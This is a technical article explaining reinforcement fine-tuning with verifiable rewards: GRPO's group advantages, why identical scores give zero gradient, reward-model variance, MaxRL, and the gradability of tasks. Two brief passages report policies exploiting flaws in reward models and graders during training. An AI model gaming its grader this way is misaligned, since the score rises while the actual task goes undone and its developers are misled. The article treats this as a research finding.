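# Reinforcement fine-tuning with verifiable graders: why an outcome must be gradable before a model can learn from it

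## How a model learns from graded attempts

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a large language model on its own attempts at a task. The model answers a prompt several times, a grader scores each answer numerically, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Companies use the method to adapt a finished model to a specialised job, such as answering tax questions. AI laboratories use it at far larger scale to teach models to reason through mathematics and write code. The method needs no demonstrations of how to reach a good answer, but it suits only tasks whose answers can be scored.

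### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy*. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. It writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer and any tool calls it makes.

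A training dataset might pair the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" with a *reference answer*, 408. In one training step, the policy produces a *group* of eight rollouts, each with a few lines of working followed by a final number. Two might end in 408, four in 398 and two in 418. The *grader*, here a short program, extracts each final number and returns a *reward* of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The *pass rate* is the probability that a single rollout on this prompt succeeds. Two successes in eight put it at around 25%, but this is a rough estimate because there are only eight rollouts.

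The algorithm then needs a level against which to judge each reward. This is the *baseline*, and the simplest choice is the group's mean, here 0.25. A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the baseline: +0.75 for each of the two correct rollouts and −0.25 for each of the six wrong ones. The update changes the weights so that the text of the rollouts with a positive advantage becomes more probable and the text of the others less so. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely known algorithm of this kind, also divides by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company's paper on its reasoning models, gives the advantage of rollout $i$ as

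$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Had all eight rollouts earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the prompt would have taught the model nothing.

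The number 408 never appears in the policy's context unless the policy writes it. The reference answer affects the weights only through the score, which applies to the whole rollout. If one of the two correct rollouts contains two errors that happen to cancel out, training reinforces its faulty reasoning as much as the other's sound reasoning. If a rollout goes wrong only in its last line, training also discourages the correct lines before it. The method relies on the expectation that, over many prompts, sound reasoning will reach the right answer more often than lucky errors will.

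The update changes the policy slightly, and the next step begins with new prompts and new rollouts. OpenAI calls this cycle "sample, grade, update" in its developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the more experimental of the two models in the DeepSeek paper, trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts, for a total of about 5.3 million over the whole run. The reward was the sum of a score for the correct final answer and a score for using the required format. The model's average accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

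Two parts of the training objective help keep the policy from changing too abruptly during such a run. To speed up training, DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches with one update each, so by the later batches the policy differed from the version that had generated the rollouts. The objective therefore uses clipping, which limits how much credit an update can gain from changing a rollout's probability. It also includes a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. The team replaced that copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without keeping the model close to its starting point.

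### Example answers, preferences and checks

Scores from a checking procedure are one of three common sources of training signal, and each requires different work from the person setting up the training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on good responses that somebody has written or collected, making it more likely to reproduce them word by word. There is no grader, and the model makes no attempts of its own. The main expense is the examples, especially when a good answer needs a long chain of reasoning that an expert would have to write out. DeepSeek-AI also argues that a model that imitates human solutions cannot easily surpass them, whereas a model that learns from results may find a route no human would have demonstrated. Based on that hypothesis, it trained R1-Zero without SFT. The resulting model reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese,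 and for the finished R1 DeepSeek-AI brought back several thousand example answers at the start of training.

A set of example answers and a set of gradable prompts can look much alike. Microsoft (2026), in an April post on its fine-tuning service, shows the question "What is the capital of France?" in both data formats. In the SFT format, "Paris" is the model's reply, which the model learns to imitate. In the reinforcement format, the conversation ends at the question, and "Paris" is in a separate field that only the grader reads. Someone has to know the answer in either case, so the reinforcement format saves no labour on a question this short. It saves a great deal when the answer is one number and the reasoning behind it runs to pages, because nobody has to write out the reasoning.

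Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of answers to train a grader. Lambert (2026), in the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, gives the standard recipe from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022: fine-tune on human demonstrations, train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then run reinforcement learning with the reward model as grader. This works for tasks with no single right answer, such as giving helpful advice, because people can often say which of two replies they prefer even when they can't define a perfect one, but it requires many such judgements. To train R1 in general helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI assembled 66,000 pairs, and for safety another 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Another language model supplied the preferences for the helpfulness pairs by judging each pair four times with the answers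 in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear enough winner.

A reward model gives a score to any text, but the score may mean little when the text is unlike anything in the model's training data. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use a reward model for mathematics and code because they had seen policies exploit flaws in reward models during long training runs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) kept the RLHF objective but gave a reward of 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise. Whoever sets up the training supplies the prompts and a way to test the answer to each one. *Tülu 3* used 29,946 such prompts. About half came from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems), two existing sets of mathematics problems with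 known answers. The rest were instructions with constraints that a program can test, each with its own checking function.

RLVR produced modest gains in Lambert and colleagues' tests. On an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT and preference training, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6%, on MATH from 42.0% to 43.7%, and on a test of instruction-following from 81.1% to 82.4%. The average across all benchmarks hardly moved, from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 93.5% on GSM8K both before and after RLVR, probably, in the team's view, because it had little left to gain there. Adding a reward model's scores to the check made results noisier and GSM8K accuracy lower than with the check alone, so the reward model was of little use where a program could already check the answer.

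Developers usually use more than one of the three. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then preference training, then RLVR. R1 used rule-based checks for reasoning problems and reward models for everything else, with SFT in between.

A reinforcement fine-tuning job may or may not be RLVR, depending on the grader the customer uses. RLVR implies a check on the outcome, and Kyars's *What is RLVR?*, the opening of a reference book on the subject, lists program execution and formal proof among the possible checks. Cloud companies sell products under the name "reinforcement fine-tuning" that accept looser graders. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) describes a choice between rule-based graders and AI judges, the latter for subjective tasks such as chatbot conversation.

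OpenAI lists five steps for customers: write a grader, upload prompts with some held back for validation, start the job, watch the intermediate versions of the model and revise the data or grader if needed, and deploy the result. The company suggests starting with between several dozen and a few hundred examples, far fewer than the 66,000 preference pairs behind R1's helpfulness training. That comparison slightly understates the work involved, because much of the effort has moved into the grader, where Microsoft advises customers to "invest disproportionate effort."

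### From a research term to a product

Lambert and colleagues introduced the term RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) in November 2024, but noted that others had already trained models this way on mathematics alone. They described RLVR as a simplified form of existing methods for improving a model's reasoning with its own correct solutions. They applied it to a wider range of tasks, made it part of a general training recipe, and published the data and code.

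In December 2024, OpenAI opened a research programme for what it called reinforcement fine-tuning, which it recommended for tasks "that can be easily graded against the 'correct' answer", in fields such as law, healthcare and finance. In the demonstration, a model was given a description of the symptoms of a patient with a rare genetic disease and had to name the genes most likely to be responsible. A grader scored its answer against the known gene. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains*, a bioinformatician at Berkeley Lab reported that the small model o1-mini outperformed the larger o1 at the task after this training. o1-mini's accuracy reached 45% on the most generous measure.

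*DeepSeek-R1* followed in January 2025 and did most to make the approach widely known. OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained its own reasoning models, but this paper gave the algorithm, the reward rules and the settings, and was accompanied by models that anyone could download. That May, OpenAI released reinforcement fine-tuning commercially for its reasoning model o4-mini, to organisations that had verified their identity. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* reported a 40% increase in performance on tax and accounting work for an early customer, Accordance, but that figure is hard to interpret without the starting score or the test.

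### Availability and scale in late 2026

OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning may in effect end before then, because OpenAI supports it only on o4-mini, and an earlier version of the page set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions.

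Other companies still sell the method. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documentation lists o4-mini for general use and GPT-5, which left preview in May 2026, only for customers Microsoft approves. Jobs pause automatically once they have cost $5,000. Amazon has moved towards open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) covers versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes Tinker, a service that leaves more to the customer, who writes the training loop and the rewards while the company runs the hardware.

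Inside the laboratories the method has grown enormously. Lambert, who was also first author of the Tülu 3 paper, compares the computing time that three models spent on pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and on reinforcement learning:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
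| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

He also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic, combined, divide their computing. The estimate has post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rising from 5% of the total at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

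GPU-hours somewhat overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because much of that time goes to generating rollouts, which uses the chips less fully than pretraining does. The number of rollouts has still risen steeply. Beam's training involved more than 100 million, about twenty times as many as R1-Zero's.

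## Why identical scores give the model nothing to learn

The model learns nothing from a group with equal rewards, and a better algorithm could not avoid this by changing how it subtracts the group's mean. The result follows from the goal of raising the expected reward, and the proof takes a few lines.

### The policy gradient

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that answer. The expected reward on the prompt is a sum over every possible answer:

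$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Training moves the weights in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is the gradient of $J$. The reward for a given answer does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

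The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ to write the gradient as an average over the policy's own answers. The rollouts are a sample of those answers, so we can use them to estimate the average without listing every possible answer, which would be impossible.

In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook on post-training, Lambert describes this formula as a product of two parts. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the weights to make an answer more likely. The number that multiplies it sets the size of the move, and its sign determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely.

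Now suppose that every answer earns the same reward, $c$. The expected gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = c \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = c\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = c\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one whatever the weights are, so no change in the weights can make every answer more likely at once. This is true whatever the shared score $c$ is, so a grader that gives every answer full marks is as useless for training as one that fails every answer.

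The updates cancel only on average. If every answer earns 1 and the algorithm multiplies each answer's gradient by the raw reward, each step still raises the probability of whichever answers the policy sampled. The next step does the same for a different sample, so the weights drift randomly.

A baseline removes this noise. Because a constant contributes nothing to the expectation, subtracting one leaves the expected gradient as it was:

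$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla J - b \cdot 0 = \nabla J$$

When all rewards equal $c$, a baseline of $c$ makes every term zero, and the wandering stops. When rewards differ, a good baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing what it estimates. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, prove this for whole batches of prompts, provided the baseline does not depend on the answer under comparison. The group's mean slightly violates this condition because it includes each rollout's own reward. For a group of eight, this shrinks the expected gradient to seven eighths of its true size without changing its direction. RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, avoids this shrinkage by comparing each rollout with the mean of the others.

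### A model with only two answers

A toy policy with one weight and two possible answers shows how large the gradient is when rewards do differ. The policy gives the right answer with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, the sigmoid function of its weight, and the wrong answer otherwise. The grader returns 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The expected reward is then $p$ itself, and

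$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)$$

The policy-gradient formula gives the same result. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the right answer and $-p$ for the wrong one. Weighting each by its probability and reward and adding them gives $p \cdot 1 \cdot (1-p) + (1-p) \cdot 0 \cdot (-p)$, which is $p(1-p)$. If the grader returned 1 for both answers, the second term would be $-p(1-p)$ and the total would be zero.

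In this model, the gradient $p(1-p)$ is also the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%, about 25 times less. At 1%, the policy therefore barely changes even though it has almost everything to gain. The gradient is just as small at 99%, but by then little improvement is left to make.

The lower the starting pass rate, the longer the policy takes to improve. If the weight moves at a speed equal to the gradient, the policy takes about 13 units of time to climb from a pass rate of 10% to 50%. Reaching 50% takes 108 units from 1% and 1,013 units from 0.1%.

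A language model has billions of weights and an astronomical number of answers, but the same factor appears. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, write the gradient for one prompt under right-or-wrong rewards as

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\big(\nabla_S - \nabla_F\big)$$

where $\nabla_S$ is the average log-probability gradient over successful answers and $\nabla_F$ the average over failed ones. The difference in brackets is the lesson itself: what separates answers that work from answers that don't. The factor in front sets how strongly the prompt teaches it.

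### GRPO's advantages, worked through

With right-or-wrong rewards, as Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives, GRPO's advantages depend only on the group's pass rate $p$:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At $p = 0.25$ these are $\sqrt{3}$ and $-\sqrt{1/3}$, the +1.73 and −0.58 of the multiplication example. Two times 1.73 balances six times 0.58, so the group's advantages sum to zero. Groups of eight come out as follows:

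| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Total size of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so subtracting the mean gives zero (0 − 0 or 1 − 1). The standard deviation is also zero, and dividing zero by zero is undefined, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. Standard implementations set the advantages to zero, while others add a small constant to the denominator, which gives the same result. The algorithm therefore treats total failure and total success the same way, although failure means that the prompt is too hard or the grader is broken, and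 success means that the policy has mastered the prompt.

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) counts the pairs of one success and one failure in a group. A group of eight attempts has 2 × 6 = 12 such pairs if two succeed and 4 × 4 = 16 if four succeed. If none or all eight succeed, there are no such pairs, so the model has no comparison to learn from.

The last column of the table sums the absolute values of the advantages. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards and no penalty term, this total is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards and limits how large GRPO's gradient can be. With one success in eight, the total is still about two thirds of its maximum, but with no successes it is zero.

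Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the total high. It changes the factor in front of the gradient from $p(1-p)$ to roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the factor falls about fivefold instead of 25-fold when the pass rate drops from 50% to 1%. Mroueh points out that the division also changes the relative emphasis on correct and wrong answers. Below a pass rate of 50%, GRPO reinforces each correct answer more strongly than it suppresses each wrong one, and above 50% it does the reverse.

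Mroueh goes on to ask where repeated GRPO training leads. Suppose that each round finds the best possible policy for its objective, including a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ that ties the policy to a fixed reference model. Leaving out a tiny smoothing constant, the odds of success after round $n$ are

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)$$

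where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's pass rate. With $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.25$ and $\beta = 1$, a heavy penalty, the pass rate goes from 25% to 77% in one round and then settles near 81%. A lighter penalty takes it closer to 100%. Mroueh proves that the settling point always lies above the reference model's pass rate, and a version of the paper for the ICML conference, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reports experiments on mathematics questions that support the predictions.

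The analysis is idealised, since real training takes small steps from noisy samples, but it shows why the starting odds matter. GRPO multiplies the reference model's odds, and the proof has to assume that those odds are above zero because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

### Groups that agree by chance

Eight equal rewards can arise in two quite different situations, and discussions of zero-variance groups often run them together.

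Every answer the policy can give may earn the same reward, for instance because the program that extracts final answers is broken and the grader marks everything wrong. The true gradient is then zero, and no baseline can help, because any baseline also contributes zero on average. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide based on the author's own training runs, lists the answer extractor among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero, along with the variance within groups.

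Identical scores may also arise by chance, when the policy's answers differ in quality but the sample doesn't show it. A policy with a pass rate of 10% will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, since $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the general probability that a group of size $G$ gets identical scores as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the pass rate. At a 10% pass rate, the reward variance is 0.09 and the true gradient is not zero, so the prompt is still a good one even though these eight rollouts gave GRPO no information.

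A single group cannot settle which situation applies, and even a large sample leaves some doubt. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) classed problems as zero-variance only if 512 rollouts agreed. A problem with a pass rate of 0.5% would still produce 512 straight failures about 8% of the time. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time, including ten that the model had failed in all of eight attempts. Seven of the ten runs began with an average reward of 0.00. Three of those stayed there, and the other four rose to 0.98 or more. So the initial zeros concealed both situations. (A high reward on the one training problem did not always mean better mathematics elsewhere, and some of these runs made the model worse on other tests.)

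When all the rollouts in a group get the same score by chance, a baseline from outside the group can recover some of the learning signal. For example, if the two-answer policy has a pass rate of 10% and earlier training has supplied a baseline of 0.1, each failed rollout has an advantage of −0.1 instead of 0. The update makes the wrong answer less likely, which, with only two possible answers, makes the right one more likely. An all-wrong group therefore still carries some information, but failures contribute only a tenth of the total expected gradient (0.009 of 0.09), and successes contribute the other 0.081.

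In a language model the benefit is less certain, because a wrong answer has more than one alternative. Decugis and colleagues observe that lowering the probability of a sampled token spreads the freed probability across the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already have. If the most likely alternatives are also wrong, the policy mostly replaces one mistake with another.

Zeng and colleagues nevertheless built such a baseline. It mixes the mean reward of the prompt's other rollouts with the mean reward of the rest of the batch, and gives the batch more weight when there are fewer rollouts per prompt. If every rollout in a group fails, the batch's weight is 0.2, and its mean reward is 0.4, then the baseline is 0.08 and each failure has an advantage of −0.08. On mathematics problems, with four rollouts per question, models trained with this baseline outperformed models trained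 with RLOO.

*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) sorts prompts into clusters by meaning, keeps a running record of the rewards in each cluster, and blends the cluster's mean and variance with the group's own. If a cluster has averaged 0.3 with a variance of 0.21, and the cluster and group statistics are weighted equally, each rollout in an all-wrong group receives an advantage of about −0.46 rather than zero. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 51.7 on a set of mathematics benchmarks, against 45.5 for the team's own GRPO run and 19.1 before training. The gain over GRPO is large, but the method changes the advantages of every group, including those with mixed scores, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from groups with identical scores.

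These baselines add noise to training when the policy has no chance of succeeding. A borrowed baseline above zero then gives every failure a negative advantage, and the resulting updates cancel only on average. Using the group's own mean as the baseline would remove this noise.

### Why the weights can move anyway

The weights can still change when every advantage is zero. GRPO's objective often includes a KL penalty alongside the reward term, and the advantages multiply only the reward term. Zero advantages therefore remove the reward term but leave the penalty, whose gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

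At the start of training, this pull is also zero because the policy and the reference model are identical. Once mixed groups have moved the policy, every zero-variance group in later batches contributes only the pull. Some training objectives also include an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over more answers and can still change the weights when scores are identical, because its gradient does not depend on the grader. Many optimisers also keep a running average of past gradients, so the weights can keep changing for a while after the current gradient falls to zero.

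*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested the extreme case by running GRPO on 190 zero-variance problems, some that the model always solved and some that it never did. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the remaining updates, which restrained the policy without teaching it anything. A practitioner who watches only the loss or the size of the weight changes could mistake these updates for learning.

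### When scores are nearly identical

Exactly equal rewards are the limiting case of a broader result. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for any prompt $x$ the gradient of the expected reward $V$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma(x;\theta)\, \Big(\text{STD}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{2/3}$$

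Here $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how much a small change in the weights can alter the raw numbers that the network converts into token probabilities. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's answers. As this standard deviation shrinks to zero, the gradient does too.

The bound is loose for right-or-wrong rewards. As the pass rate drops from 50% to 1%, the bound falls about threefold, while the gradient of the two-answer model falls 25-fold. But the theorem covers any reward within a fixed range, including partial credit, whatever the average reward is. A prompt on which nearly every likely answer earns 0.6 therefore gives the model as little to learn from as one on which nearly every answer earns zero.

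Razin and colleagues show that the problem also occurs in PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on. Adam, the usual optimiser, does not fix it, because Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch and a prompt with a tiny gradient remains tiny relative to the others.

The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, both very small by present standards, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the seven, the model's answers to many prompts before fine-tuning earned low, nearly equal rewards. NarrativeQA, for example, asks a question about a passage, but the model often continued the passage instead of answering, and these continuations all scored about equally badly.

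Reinforcement fine-tuning changed rewards least on prompts whose initial rewards varied little. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement fine-tuning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning, which does not depend on the spread. On IMDB, which has few prompts with a small spread, the correlation was 0.72 under both methods.

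Training could also fail because the policy never happens to sample a good answer, even if the gradient itself is fine. To separate the two explanations, the team built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact expected gradient without sampling. They first trained small networks to spread their probability evenly over several labels for each example, then gave a reward of 1 for a single label and −1 for all others. Reinforcement learning easily found the rewarded label when it was among those to which the network already gave high probability. When it was not, training made little progress in a reasonable time, even with the exact gradient. Supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward on both kinds of example.

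Razin and colleagues also prove that, for simple linear models, reinforcement learning needs time that grows at least as fast as one over the square of the initial reward spread, while supervised learning needs time that grows only with the logarithm of one over the spread. The two-answer policy behaves the same way. Its pass rate takes 1,013 units of time to climb from 0.1% to 50% when training maximizes expected reward, but about 8 when training instead raises the log-probability of the right answer.

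The obvious remedies did not work on NarrativeQA. With default settings, reinforcement fine-tuning reached an average training reward of 0.10:

| Training on NarrativeQA | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Sampling temperature 1.5, 2 and 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
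| Supervised fine-tuning first, then default settings | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate scales up every prompt's contribution by the same factor, so the weak ones stay just as weak relative to the others. A higher temperature makes the policy's choices more random, which can create some spread in the rewards, but there are so many possible outputs that the added randomness rarely leads to a good answer. Only an initial round of supervised fine-tuning helped, because it enabled the policy to produce some good answers. The team left larger models and rewards learned from human preferences to later work.

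### An accurate grader can be a slow teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model learned from preferences by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers in the right order. In a follow-up paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy is not enough. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. The gradient is then small and training is slow. They prove that the minimum time for a given improvement scales as the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold.

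Researchers tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with an existing high-quality reward model standing in for true human preference. They trained five ordinary reward models to imitate it and constructed a sixth that ranked answers perfectly but scored them close together. They normalised all the scores to a common scale, because multiplying every reward by ten would otherwise raise the variance a hundredfold without adding information. The perfect ranker had a reward variance of 0.111. The five ordinary models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630, but on the policy's own answers they ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly.

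Training with the reward model that ranked answers perfectly raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Over the first pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers. The exact values mean little, because they come from only a few reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. Surprisingly, for the first couple of passes, one of the reward models worked better than the true reward itself, whose variance was only 0.256.

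The advantage of a less accurate grader is temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the graders that imitated it, and could fall as the policy learned to exploit their errors. More variance in the scores makes the policy change faster, but whether that change is an improvement depends on the grader's accuracy.

GRPO weakens the result in one respect because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the scores. A grader that returns 0.50 and 0.51 therefore produces the same advantages as one that returns 0 and 1. (The experiment on Pythia used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.) But the division enlarges meaningless differences as much as real ones, and it cannot create a difference between answers that the grader scores the same.

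Razin and colleagues also prove that the variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model, because only answers that the policy is likely to give count towards it. A grader that separates one model's answers well may therefore give another model's answers nearly equal scores. In their experiments with publicly available reward models, the best one differed from one language model to the next.

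### An objective that does not fade

All of these results concern training on expected reward, and a different goal has a different gradient. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose raising the logarithm of the pass rate instead. Their method, MaxRL, starts from the gradient

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\, \nabla p$$

Dividing by $p$ gives much more weight to prompts on which the model rarely succeeds. In the two-answer model, the gradient becomes $p(1-p)/p = 1-p$, which is 0.99 at a pass rate of 1%. It now vanishes only when the policy is nearly perfect. The resulting objective is the one used in supervised fine-tuning, applied to the probability of being correct instead of the probability of one particular text.

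That looks like an escape from the whole argument, and for the ideal gradient it is. The trouble is that nobody can compute the ideal gradient for a language model. MaxRL estimates it by averaging over the successful rollouts only, dividing by the number of successes where ordinary methods divide by the number of attempts. If no rollout succeeds, there is nothing to average and the estimate is zero. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, give the expected result with $N$ rollouts as

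$$\big[1 - (1-p)^{N-1}\big]\, \nabla \log p$$

The factor in brackets is close to one when successes are common and close to zero when they are rare. In the two-answer model, the expected gradients at three pass rates are:

| Method | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 1% | Pass rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 0.48 | 0.037 | 0.0039 |
| MaxRL, 16 rollouts | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.015 |
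| Exact gradient of $\log p$ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

MaxRL beats GRPO on hard prompts by a factor of nearly four in both columns. It still falls far short of the exact gradient, because at a pass rate of 0.1% only 1.6% of groups contain a success. Reaching half the exact value would take 70 rollouts at a pass rate of 1% and 694 at 0.1%. Chen and colleagues note that multiplying the estimate to make up the shortfall would leave the number of groups without a success unchanged and magnify the noise in the others. A group whose answers are all correct produces zero advantages under both MaxRL and GRPO.

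The extra weight on hard prompts helps in practice when the model sometimes solves them. Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. With many attempts per problem, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same chance of at least one success. In a maze-solving task, a small model trained using MaxRL with four rollouts per maze did better than one trained using RLOO with 128.

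MaxRL as published handles only right-or-wrong rewards, and it still requires a policy that sometimes succeeds. Before the maze experiment, the researchers gave their model a short round of supervised training to make sure its initial pass rate was above zero.

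## Deciding whether a task can be graded

Before training starts, a developer can find out whether the policy's answers to a task will receive different scores, and whether those scores will be meaningful. This takes a batch of trial answers and some of an expert's time, which uses far fewer resources than a failed training run.

### Gradable, verifiable and correct

A task is *gradable* if some procedure can turn each answer into a number. It is *verifiable* if the same answer always gets the same score and the score is meant to measure whether the answer succeeds. The score is *correct* if it matches whether the answer actually succeeds.

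One example task is translating a question about a company's sales into SQL, the language of database queries. A language model can grade this task by rating each query out of ten, but it may give the same query a six today and an eight tomorrow. Counting the query's characters gives the same number every time but doesn't measure whether the query is correct. A program can verify the answer by running the query and comparing the result with that of a reference query. But if the person who wrote the reference query misread the question, the program will consistently reject right answers.

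Errors in training data are hard to find. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* describes cleaning the training data from BIRD, a set of text-to-SQL tasks. OpenAI's model o3 and a human expert reviewed every example. When o3 flagged an error, it was right 90.6% of the time, but it caught only 24.5% of the errors that humans flagged, so relying on o3 alone would have left about three quarters of those errors in place.

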